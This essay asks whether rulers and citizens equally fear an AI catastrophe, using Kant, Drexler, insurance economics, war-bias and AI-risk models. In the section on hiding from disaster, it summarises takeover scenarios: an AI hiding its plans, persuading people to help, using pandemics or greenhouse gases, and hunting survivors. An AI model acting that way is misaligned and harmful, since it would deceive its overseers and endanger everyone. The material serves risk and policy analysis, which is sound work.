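# Do Rulers and Citizens Share the Same Interest in Avoiding an AI Catastrophe?

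## The argument and its premises

Leaders start wars and arms races, but most of the deaths and expense fall on citizens. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem. A state whose AI systems were far better than its rivals' could gain great wealth and military power, and its leader would have a lot of influence over both. But trying to build such systems could also end in disaster, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that very capable systems do what their makers want. If rulers stand to gain much more than citizens from getting ahead of rival states, they may accept dangers that citizens would refuse.

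A ruler here means a person or very small group, elected or not, whose decision commits a state. How far a ruler's interests differ from those of citizens depends partly on the ruler's exposure to a disaster, meaning how much of what the ruler values the disaster would destroy. Exposure varies with the kind of disaster. Extinction kills everyone, including the ruler and the ruler's family. A survivable catastrophe kills or ruins many people but leaves some alive, and the ruler may be among them.

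### Kant's monarch

Kant gives a classic statement of the problem in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states could end war permanently. He argues that citizens hesitate to go to war when their consent is required, as it is under what he calls a republican constitution, because they would have to fight, pay for the war themselves, repair the devastation and carry a debt that later wars would never let them clear. Where the people have no such say, going to war is "the easiest thing in the world to decide upon". The ruler there owns the state and is not a member of it, and he gives up none of his dinners, hunting, country houses or court functions by going to war. He can resolve on it "as on a pleasure party for the most trivial reasons".

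Later in the essay, Kant says that a sovereign's splendor lies in having thousands ready to sacrifice themselves "without his needing to place himself in the least danger". In a footnote, he describes a Greek emperor who offered to settle a quarrel with a Bulgarian prince by duel. The prince answered that a smith who has tongs does not take glowing iron out of the fire with his hands.

Kant uses "republican" to mean a representative government that separates the executive from the legislature, not a democracy. Such a government is restrained from war because the people who would bear the burdens have to agree to it. In this respect, an elected leader who can commit a country to a weapons program without anyone's consent is closer to Kant's monarch than to his republic. Such a leader may receive a large share of the gains from the gamble but bear a small share of its burdens, an imbalance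 that later writers on war call political bias.

All of this concerns ordinary wars, but Kant also considered a war of extermination, which could destroy both sides and leave perpetual peace "only in the vast burial ground of the human race". Elsewhere he writes of a "vast grave that swallows both the atrocities and their perpetrators". A king killed in such a war would lose everything, including his dinners and his hunting. Kant says that states must absolutely forbid such a war and every means that leads to it. He does not say that kings would hold back for fear of their own destruction, perhaps because he did not trust fear to restrain them.

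### Drexler's case for sharing

One way to narrow the gap between rulers' and citizens' interests is to show that winning is worth less than it seems. The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known argument of this kind about AI in a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), and again in an essay with the same title (2024). He argued that AI could expand productive capacity so much that fighting over shares would stop making sense. "Paretotopian" comes from economics, where a change is Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "actors" are individuals, companies or states, so applying the argument to rulers in particular takes a further step.

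Drexler begins with two actors who divide a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. He then lets the stock grow and assumes that utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of an actor's resources adds the same amount of utility. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Drexler makes the point with diagrams, but a small calculation shows its size. Suppose that each actor starts with half of everything, and that total resources grow a thousandfold. An actor who keeps a 50% share gains ln(1000), or about 6.91 units of utility. Moving from a 50% to a 90% share of the enlarged total multiplies that actor's holdings by 1.8, which adds ln(1.8), or about 0.59 units. The bigger share therefore adds about 8.5% of what the growth itself added. With less growth the picture is very different, as these illustrative figures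 show:

| Growth in total resources | Utility from growth, keeping a 50% share | Extra utility from taking 90% | Extra as a share of the utility from growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | no growth to compare |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.59 | 145% |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 0.59 | 8.5% |

The extra utility from taking 90% is the same in every row, but the amount the actor already has without a fight changes. The other party's position changes too. If total resources grow by half and one actor takes 90%, the other party falls from 0.5 units to 0.15 and has strong reason to resist. If resources grow a thousandfold, the same division leaves the other party with 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

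Drexler then adds the cost of conflict. "Greed brings risk", as he put it in the talk, because an actor who tries to grab nearly everything creates opposition that a fair offer would not. Suppose that a failed grab leaves the actor exactly where it started, with none of the new wealth. On the figures above, a chance of failure of about 8% is then enough to cancel the whole benefit of aiming for 90%. A failed grab could end much worse than that, and Drexler's essay mentions global destruction as a possible cost. (The logarithmic scale breaks down at that point. It gives no finite value to having nothing, so anyone who wants to weigh death against wealth needs a separate assumption about how bad death is.)

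If anything, the logarithmic scale overstates the appeal of enormous wealth. Drexler points out that most people would care far more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling an enormous windfall, even though the formula treats the two as equal. A more serious weakness is that the argument requires a single decision by people who foresee the whole expansion. If growth arrives in steps of 50% and rulers bargain over each step, every round looks like the middle row of the table, where a larger share is worth more than the growth. Drexler accepts that the argument works only if decision-makers understand the prospect in advance, and in 2018 he thought the prospect was outside the bounds of serious policy discussion.

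Rulers may also want power over other people. Wealth can grow a thousandfold for everyone at once, but this power cannot, because if one ruler gives the orders, another has to take them, however rich both become. A ruler who cares about such power gains as much by going from half of it to nine-tenths after the expansion as before. Drexler argues that abundance can soften rivalry over status to some degree, since everyone could live very well while the rich stayed ahead of the poor, but he concedes that "the value placed on power over others remains problematic". In the talk he had called preserving relative status while reducing oppression a more challenging task, and he observed that people object to others' resources because their owners tend to use them at everyone else's expense. He hopes that genuinely defensive military systems could make one party's wealth harmless to the rest, though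 he says in the essay that the idea needs more investigation.

The objection is especially strong in the case of rulers. People who fight their way to the top of a state presumably care more about power than most people do, and the winner of a contest over advanced AI might gain a kind of power that no ruler has ever held.

### The reply in four premises

We can grant that rulers would gain far more than citizens from winning. The reply is based instead on what they would lose, and it has four premises.

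1. Extinction kills rulers too. This is true by definition. What needs evidence is that the disaster a ruler risks would in fact be extinction and not a survivable catastrophe.
2. Rulers cannot insure against it. A ruler who loses a war may still have money abroad and a friendly country to flee to. After extinction there is no country to flee to and nobody left to spend the money.
3. Rulers value survival roughly as citizens do. This is a claim about psychology. It can tolerate small differences, but it has to hold for nearly every ruler who could bring on the disaster, since one reckless exception might be enough.
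4. Rulers know the danger. People act on the risks they believe they face. A ruler who is sure that the engineers have everything under control will not fear dying from the system, however exposed that ruler really is.

If all four premises hold, rulers and citizens have about the same reason to fear the worst outcome. Their interests differ mainly over how good it would be to win, and they may disagree a great deal about that.

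The word "mainly" is needed because a ruler might survive some catastrophes. If a ruler can expect to survive, Kant's complaint applies unchanged, and ruler and citizen differ over the losses as well as the gains.

The reply depends very little on a ruler's good character. Kant's monarch can care only about his meals and his country houses and still have reason to avoid a catastrophe, because he cannot enjoy them if he is dead. But the reply supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to at first, because two people who would lose the same thing can still disagree about whether to gamble if one of them would win much more.

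The premises fit some dangers from AI better than others. An AI weapon that obeys its owner mostly threatens other people, and its owner may face little risk. A misaligned AI system, by contrast, pursues goals its makers did not intend. If such a system became powerful enough to kill everyone, it would have no obvious reason to spare the ruler who had paid for it.

### Fear for their own lives

Versions of this reply are common in the debate over AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave one in May 2023, just after announcing that he was leaving Google. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat", and concluding that everyone "ought to be able to cooperate" on stopping an AI takeover.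 In the same remarks, however, he called it inevitable that competing companies and countries would develop the technology. He saw the shared danger as a reason to cooperate but did not take it to mean that anyone would.

Two years later Hinton was more definite. "People cooperate when interests are aligned", he told Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. He said that all countries want to prevent a takeover, and that any country that found a good way to do it would gladly share the method. The cooperation he suggested is modest. Each country would do its own research on making AI beneficial and publish the results, which a ruler can agree to without slowing AI development at all.

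Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, goes much further and calls for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. In June 2026 he wrote in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building such a system. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the British MP Alex Sobel has since introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, on September 8, 2026, and Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced legislation in the United States. A ban in one country does little good if rulers elsewhere keep pursuing superintelligence, so the proposal depends heavily on whether they would join.

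Hinton and Miotti both speak of what countries want. But Kant pointed out that a ruler's interest can differ from the country's, so a disaster that would be bad for China or the United States might not be bad for the person in charge. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill every human being, including rulers. On the book's website, in response to the question "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", they write that states that understood the threat would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it "out of fear for their own lives". They argue that leaders who expect "themselves and their children to die" will keep such a treaty sincerely.

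This is the strongest form of the reply because it leaves rulers and citizens almost no potential gain to disagree about. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to being able to harness a superintelligence, so they see nothing to gain from winning the race. They accept that a state might be reckless enough to gamble on a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of everyone dying, but they do not think the odds are anything like that.

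Their main example is North Korea. It broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies because, they say, it understands that nobody wins a nuclear holocaust. Leaders risk war and sometimes go to war, but they do not seek their own destruction. The example is decent evidence that even a very isolated ruler wants to live, but much weaker evidence that such a ruler would obey a ban on building something. North Korea's leaders built the bomb, which made them safer, and refrained from using it, which would probably have killed them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building superintelligence is itself fatal, and a ruler would have to recognize this even though building it looks a lot like the step that worked for North Korea.

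Yudkowsky and Soares have a second argument for the case of a leader who does not see the danger. Suppose that the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all believed that their survival depended on nobody building a superintelligence, and made clear that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their lives. A doubter would probably not want to defy them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that enforcement may require military force, and they cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent. Even if the doubter does not believe that a machine will kill him, he has reason to fear for himself if he believes that the coalition will attack. But the coalition can form only if its members are already afraid of the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept this condition. They think their case is easy to follow, but they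 leave open whether world leaders will come to believe it.

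## Why extinction cannot be insured against

The reply's second premise is that rulers cannot insure against extinction. People use "insure" loosely for three things that the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished in a 1972 paper, *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. Market insurance is a contract that pays the holder if a loss occurs. Self-insurance is spending that makes a loss smaller, and self-protection is spending that makes it less likely.

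Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year. A fair policy, priced at the average payout, costs $300 a year and covers the whole loss. Sprinklers might limit the damage to $100,000, which is called self-insurance. New wiring might halve the chance of a fire, which is called self-protection.

The line between self-insurance and self-protection depends on what counts as the loss. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025) treats smoke detectors as self-protection. They do not stop fires from starting, but they make a serious fire less likely. Similarly, a bunker that kept a ruler alive through a disaster would prevent that disaster from being an extinction. It is therefore trivially true that nobody can self-insure against extinction. The important question is whether a ruler could prepare to survive a disaster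 that would otherwise kill everyone.

### Why no policy could pay out

Fire insurance works because few houses burn down in the same year. If 1,000 owners each pay $300, the fund collects $300,000, enough to replace the one house that burns in an average year. If the only danger were instead a single fire that would destroy all 1,000 houses, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, each owner would face the same risk and the fair price would still be $300. But when the fire came, the fund would owe $300 million and have only a tiny fraction of it. Pooling works for individual risks, such as separate house fires, because the owners whose houses survive pay for those whose houses burn. It fails for a common risk, such as the single large fire, because every owner loses a house at the same time.

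The town could still buy cover from people who live elsewhere. *Economics of Catastrophes* describes risk pooling as a way for people outside a catastrophe to share the victims' losses, and very large losses must be shared among very many people. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests covering AI catastrophes much as the United States covers nuclear meltdowns. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a meltdown, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. But even a government can pay only if it still exists and has taxpayers. Cook and Graham (1977) note in a footnote to *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* that fair insurance needs a large group of potential insurers whose total wealth stays the same whether or not the loss occurs. Extinction cannot meet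 this condition because no potential insurers would survive it.

Even if someone could pay, the money would be no use. Cook and Graham study things that money cannot replace, such as good health or one's own life. They define compensation as the payment that would leave someone as well off after the loss as before it, and they allow that there may be no finite payment large enough to compensate a person for losing their life. People do buy life insurance, but the money goes to the survivors. On Cook and Graham's account, a household would insure each member for roughly what that person contributes to its finances, plus the cost of the funeral.

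Cook and Graham also quote the economist E. J. Mishan, who imagined a man so poor that his family was likely to starve. Such a man might agree to die if the family gained enough by it. A ruler might similarly accept a risk of assassination if the heirs would stay rich. Extinction rules out the bargain because the heirs die too.

### Spending before the end

A payment made before the disaster would reach someone alive. A ruler who expected extinction could arrange something similar by borrowing from people who did not expect it, with repayment due after the expected date. Spending savings early has the same effect. Both are sensible up to a point, since money saved for after extinction is wasted.

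But spending early moves pleasure forward without replacing the lost years of life. If a ruler expects to live another 30 years and then learns that the world will end in 10, savings meant for 30 years allow three times the spending in each remaining year. To make up for the 20 lost years, each remaining year would have to be three times as good as it would otherwise have been. A poor person might come close to that with three times the money. Kant's monarch already has the dinners and the country houses, so three times the money would improve his years much less.

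The plan is even riskier when extinction is only a possibility. A ruler who put the chance of extinction at 10% and spent everything would have a 90% chance of surviving with no money left. Having slightly less to look forward to would also give the ruler slightly less reason to prevent extinction. This effect is probably small, because most of what a person loses by dying is life itself rather than wealth.

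### Whether being uninsured makes rulers careful

People without insurance have more reason to prevent losses. Ehrlich and Becker, quoted by Healthcare Economist, explain that market insurance usually discourages self-protection when the insurer cannot observe it, because insurance narrows the gap between the holder's income with and without the loss. Cook and Graham borrow an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a community without fire insurance suffers one $10,000 fire a year. The community may find it worth renting a fire engine for $12,000 a year to prevent that fire. If the residents could form an insurance pool, the engine would be worth only $10,000 to them, and they would do better to let the house burn and share the loss. Extinction would leave nobody to share the loss, so rulers cannot rely on insurance instead of prevention.

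Insurance can also make people more careful, because insurers who expect to pay claims have reason to demand precautions. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, and argue that insurers should test AI systems in a similar way. But insurers have no such motive in the case of extinction, because nobody would be alive to make a claim. The lack of insurance therefore removes one reason for a ruler to be careless, but it also removes the pressure from insurers to take precautions, leaving only the ruler's own wish to stay alive.

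### Hiding from the disaster

Shelters are the obvious way for rulers to insure themselves, and several governments already have them. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) asked when specially built refuges would save humanity, and he was mostly skeptical. Many people would survive an asteroid's impact, and grain stores, livestock and fish would feed some of them afterward. In a pandemic, more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples would be very hard to infect. A refuge would add little in these cases because other people would probably survive without it.

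Beckstead's argument about refuges is much less reassuring when applied to rulers, because he asked whether humanity needs a refuge, whereas a ruler wants to know whether the people inside it would live. Even if a refuge makes no difference to humanity because millions survive elsewhere, it may save its owner's life. Beckstead allows that a secret, isolated and well-stocked refuge might escape the fighting over food after a catastrophe. A ruler may well be able to self-insure against asteroids and pandemics.

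Beckstead classes runaway AI with alien invasion as an "overkill" disaster, in which refuges are of limited use because the hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". Unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI system could search for survivors. The distinction is good, but Beckstead does not work out how such a system would find and kill everybody.

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to do so with two colleagues. He described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for ways in which AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change to kill every human being:

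- Launching all of the world's nuclear weapons, more than 12,000 warheads, would most likely leave survivors.
- A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases could probably be nearly 100% lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.
- A few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases, far more powerful than carbon dioxide, could heat the planet until people could live nowhere on it. The gases would last for hundreds or thousands of years.

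A ruler in a sealed bunker is in much the same position as one of those isolated communities. The bunker might protect against the diseases but would do little against the gases, because, as Beckstead notes, shelters generally hold no more than about a year's food. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015) is more hopeful about long stays, and proposes making food by chemical synthesis and removing waste heat through groundwater or ice. That would let people hide for much longer, which would help a great deal if nothing were trying to find and kill them.

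Vermeer's team concluded that it would be immensely hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing. It would also need to keep running without human help after society collapsed, because killing the survivors would take further action.

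The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI system that had taken control would probably keep it, and would then have billions of years to carry out its plans. It could order some people to kill the rest, or trick a small group into building the weapons. If that is right, a bunker with ten years of food would protect its occupants for only ten years.

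This reply assumes that the AI stays in control and still wants the survivors dead. If a system instead killed most people as a side effect, and then broke down because nobody was left to run the power stations, a sheltered ruler might survive. The premise that rulers cannot insure themselves therefore holds against an AI that is able and willing to keep searching for survivors, but it is much weaker against one that does enormous damage and then stops.

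### The Mars exchange

A ruler might also try to get far away. In 2012, Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and showed him around his rocket factory. According to Magzter's *The Control Key*, Musk told him that rockets to Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to the list of threats. In a New York Times version relayed by Gizmodo and Business Insider, Hassabis also said that the plan would work only if the machines did not follow people to Mars.

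Hassabis wanted Musk's money at the time, and the anecdote isn't evidence of what AI can do, but the reasoning is sound. The distance to Mars would be excellent protection against a pandemic on Earth, but an AI system that had taken over the Earth would presumably control its rockets too. A ruler also has a special reason to dislike the plan, because it would be hard to govern a country on Earth from Mars.

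Gizmodo reports that Musk soon invested heavily in DeepMind to help shape AI and control its future. In Ehrlich and Becker's terms, his aim had shifted from self-insurance to self-protection. It is less clear whether the money made anyone safer, because investing in an AI company also helps it build more capable systems.

### Protection that a ruler has to share

Most of what rulers spend on their own safety does little for anyone else. Bodyguards protect a president from assassins but make citizens no safer. But a ruler who makes extinction less likely, for instance by refusing to deploy an AI system that the engineers cannot control, lowers the danger for every citizen by the same amount, even if the ruler does not care about them at all.

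How hard a selfish ruler would try to prevent extinction depends on how much it would cost. Cook and Graham show that even when no sum would compensate a person for a loss that was sure to happen, the amount they would pay for a small cut in its probability can be finite. They also think that, for most such irreplaceable things, people would pay more as they grow richer. Suppose that each citizen would pay $50,000 to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that a very rich ruler would pay $5 million. In a country of 50 million people, the cut would be worth $2.5 trillion to the citizens in total, 500,000 times what it would be worth to the ruler.

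If rulers had to pay for prevention themselves, they would therefore refuse many measures that their countries badly needed. But they can usually spend public money, so safety research costs them as little personally as war cost Kant's monarch. Prevention becomes difficult when it means giving up the lead over a rival state, because the ruler then suffers a heavy personal loss that taxes cannot cover.

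Rulers may also hope that somebody else will pay for prevention. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies self-insurance and self-protection to whole countries, where a safer world benefits even states that did nothing to bring it about. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) studied insured individuals whose losses can spread to one another, as a fire spreads between houses. Each person's precautions protect the others too, so people who cannot coordinate spend too little on precautions. Kunreuther and Muermann find that this can be partly corrected by deductibles, which leave part of each loss with the policyholder, or by insurance that makes the party at fault pay. Both remedies rely on insurance, which is unavailable for extinction, so rulers who want one another to contribute will have to reach some agreement.

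This link between a ruler's safety and everyone else's holds for extinction, but it is weaker for disasters that less closely resemble extinction. If a disaster leaves a tenth of humanity alive, money and allies may still be useful, and a shelter may save the people inside. A ruler who expects to survive can spend public money on a bunker without reducing the danger to everyone else.

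## The same loss does not mean the same acceptable odds

Suppose extinction is the only disaster a ruler has to worry about, and no bunker would help. The ruler and the citizen would then lose the same thing, but they could still disagree about whether to gamble if the ruler stood to gain more from success.

### When a gamble is worth taking

We can assign a value of 1 to a person's current life and 0 to death. If the gamble succeeds, life becomes worth 1 + g, where g is the gain. If it ends in disaster, life becomes worth 1 − L, where L is the loss. Both g and L are fractions of what the person would lose by dying. Someone with g = 0.1 thinks winning would add a tenth as much as death would take away. For extinction, L is 1.

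Let p be the probability of disaster. Someone who gambles gets, on average,

(1 − p)(1 + g) + p(1 − L) = 1 + (1 − p)g − pL.

Someone who refuses keeps 1. The gamble is therefore acceptable when (1 − p)g ≥ pL, and dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by L gives

p / (1 − p) ≤ g / L.

The left side is the odds of disaster against success, so g/L is the person's acceptable odds, the highest odds at which they would still gamble. These odds correspond to a disaster probability of g / (g + L).

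Suppose a citizen and a ruler have illustrative gains of g = 0.1 and g = 0.5, with L = 1 for both. The citizen's acceptable odds are 1 to 10, a 1 in 11 chance of extinction (about 9.1%). The ruler's are 1 to 2, a 1 in 3 chance (about 33%). The table shows what each would gain or lose on average by gambling at three levels of risk.

| Risk of extinction | Citizen | Ruler | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
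| 5% | +0.045 | +0.425 | Both |
| 20% | −0.12 | +0.20 | Only the ruler |
| 50% | −0.45 | −0.25 | Neither |

If the chance of catastrophe is above 33%, a ruler and a citizen who are equally exposed to it would both refuse the gamble. Between 9.1% and 33%, the ruler would gamble with the lives of citizens who would refuse.

The ruler's acceptable odds of disaster are five times the citizen's because the ruler would gain five times as much and lose the same amount. Equal exposure still keeps the ruler's odds much lower than they would be if the ruler had less to lose. For a ruler who stood to lose only a tenth as much as the citizen, the same gain would justify an 83% risk of disaster.

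The calculation assumes that refusing the gamble keeps life as it is. A ruler who expects a rival to build the system anyway does not have that choice.

### The 95-to-5 gamble

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might accept a 5% risk of extinction to win great power. But a ruler would not have to be reckless to take this gamble. It is acceptable to anyone whose gain is at least 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, times their loss, even if they love life and understand the danger perfectly. In the example above, the citizen would accept it too.

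Yudkowsky and Soares think the real risk is far higher. If it were 95%, a person would accept it only if winning added nineteen times as much value as death would take away. It is hard to imagine what a ruler could win that would be worth so much. Their argument that leaders will hold back out of fear for their own lives is therefore convincing if the leaders think disaster is nearly certain, but fear of death is not enough to stop them if they think the risk is 5%.

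The economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. These estimates concern AI in general, not one ruler's project. The two medians fall on either side of the citizen's limit of 9.1%, so the ruler and the citizen would both gamble at 5%, but only the ruler would at 10%.

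Making AI safer can even increase the danger. Suppose that a system has a 50% chance of killing everyone. The ruler refuses to build it, and nobody dies. Engineers then reduce the risk to 30%, and the ruler goes ahead. Everyone now faces a 30% chance of extinction instead of none. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers this kind of problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The paper suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk.

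This happens only if the ruler would have refused the more dangerous system. A ruler who wrongly thought that system was safe would have built it anyway, and then the engineers' work saves lives.

### Jackson and Morelli's model of war

Economists have studied the same imbalance between gains and losses in decisions about war. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli consider two countries that may fight over wealth. Fighting costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, whether it wins or loses. The winner takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. One person in each country decides whether to fight, and war follows if either wants it.

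Jackson and Morelli define that person's political bias, B, as their share of the country's gains divided by their share of its losses. A leader who would collect 5% of the gains and bear 1% of the losses has a bias of 5. So does a leader who would collect five millionths of the gains and bear one millionth of the losses, because only the ratio matters. A leader with a bias of 1 sees the war the same way the whole country does.

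If q is the chance of winning, the leader wants war when

B × q × G × (rival's wealth) > [C + (1 − q) × G] × (own wealth).

The left side is the average gain multiplied by the leader's bias. The right side is the average loss, which includes the cost of fighting and the wealth the country would hand over if it lost.

Jackson and Morelli give an example in which two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. The average gain is 20 and the average loss, including the cost of war, is 30, so an unbiased leader stays at peace. A leader with a bias of 3 counts the gain as 60 and attacks. For two equal countries, a leader wants war when the bias is greater than 1 + 2C/G, where C is the cost of war and G is the amount the winner takes. In this example, that threshold is 1.5.

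The bias does not have to come from money. Jackson and Morelli include the power or personal recognition that a leader might get from winning, and they point out that elected leaders can be biased too, for instance if a war would help them get re-elected. (A leader who fears losing office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.)

Their first proposition describes what happens if the countries cannot pay each other to keep the peace. If both leaders are unbiased, at most one of them wants war. The rest of the proposition concerns biased leaders, and it supports both sides of the argument about rulers:

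- For any fixed biases, neither leader wants war if the ratio of costs to gains, C/G, is high enough.
- For any fixed ratio of costs to gains, both leaders want war if their biases are large enough.

To illustrate both results, suppose that a war between the two equal countries would be much more destructive, costing each of them 80% of its wealth, and that the winner would take the loser's remaining 20%. The threshold rises from 1.5 to 9. The leader with a bias of 3 now wants peace, but a leader with a bias of 10 would still attack.

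A payment can sometimes persuade a biased leader not to go to war. In Jackson and Morelli's example, if one leader has a bias of 3 and the other is unbiased, the unbiased leader can prevent the war by handing over 10, if the other keeps the bargain. If both have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent it. A ruler tempted to take a moderate risk with AI might also accept compensation for holding back, if the other side could trust the ruler to do so.

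But the possibility of payment also gives citizens a reason to choose an aggressive leader. Jackson and Morelli show that a country can do better with a leader biased toward war, because rivals will pay more to keep that leader peaceful. Citizens who would hate their ruler to gamble on AI may still want other countries to think the ruler might. If two rival countries both try this, each may end up with a leader who does want to gamble.

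### Applying the model to extinction

In Jackson and Morelli's model, leaders risk part of a country's wealth and are still alive if they lose. Adapting the model to extinction requires a different measure of the loss. A king may own a tenth of his country's wealth, but in an extinction he loses his own life, as each citizen does.

One way to adapt the model is to compare ruler and citizen directly. The ruler in the earlier example gains five times as much as the citizen and loses the same amount, so the ruler's bias is 5, which is also the ratio between their acceptable odds. Equal exposure to the losses removes any bias that comes from escaping them, but not bias that comes from receiving more of the gains.

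Both halves of the proposition have counterparts for rulers and citizens. If the gains are fixed, both would refuse the gamble once the risk of extinction was high enough. They would also both accept any fixed risk short of certainty if the gains were large enough. The second claim assumes that gains can grow without limit. That makes sense for wealth, since a leader can always own more, but it is less obvious when gains are measured against the value of being alive, because even unlimited wealth may improve a life by only a limited amount.

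### How much wealth could be worth

Jones had already worked on this problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year people use it. Everyone gets the same growth and faces the same risk, so his simplest model has no separate ruler, and the size of the population doesn't affect the answer.

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. That risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is 10. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and life becomes more valuable in comparison, so at some point another year of AI is no longer worth the risk.

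When people should stop running the AI depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value. On the logarithmic scale that Drexler used, each doubling of consumption is worth the same. People should then run the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as they do now, and accept about a 1 in 3 chance of extinction over that period. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

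The results also depend heavily on the yearly risk. At 2% instead of 1%, people should not use the AI at all, even on the logarithmic scale. Jones says that both risk figures are made up.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may also halve. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that is acceptable in the model for some of these cases.

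| Value of each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the one before | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| Half as much as the one before | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| A quarter as much as the one before | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the cutoff by comparing the value of life with and without AI, which is equivalent to setting L = 1 in the odds formula. A cutoff of 4.9% corresponds to a gain of about 0.05, and a cutoff of 35% to a gain of about 0.54. Two people offered the same growth could therefore disagree as much as the citizen and the ruler in the earlier example, only because extra consumption loses value faster for one of them.

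The middle row shows why even infinite consumption may not justify a large risk. With Jones's numbers, a year of life is worth 6 units to an average American today, and no amount of consumption can raise that above 7. The gain is at most 1/6 of the current value, which would justify a risk of up to 1 in 7, or about 14%. Jones's figure is lower, at 7.1%, because people would grow richer even without AI and so have less to gain from it. If this row is right, no amount of wealth alone could persuade an average person to accept a 20% chance of extinction.

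### Longer lives

AI might also help people live longer. In the middle row of Jones's results, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29.0%. The increase is so large because extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, while an extra year of life is worth about as much as the year that extinction would take. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being "in the same units".

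Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the cutoff. With infinite consumption and no change in the death rate, Jones finds that giving the future more weight lowers the middle row's cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what matters. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would also live longer.

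In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by considering only people who are already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. If he is right, rulers and citizens might agree to take the risk despite their shared fear of extinction.

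Longer lives could also widen the gap, because many rulers are old. Suppose that a ruler expects to live another 10 years, a citizen expects another 50, and AI would give each of them 20 more good years. The gain is 2 times the ruler's remaining years and 0.4 times the citizen's. If every year counts equally, the ruler would accept up to a 67% risk of extinction, and the citizen up to 29%. Both would die in an extinction, but the ruler would lose fewer years. A ruler who cared a lot about children and grandchildren would be more cautious, since they would die as well.

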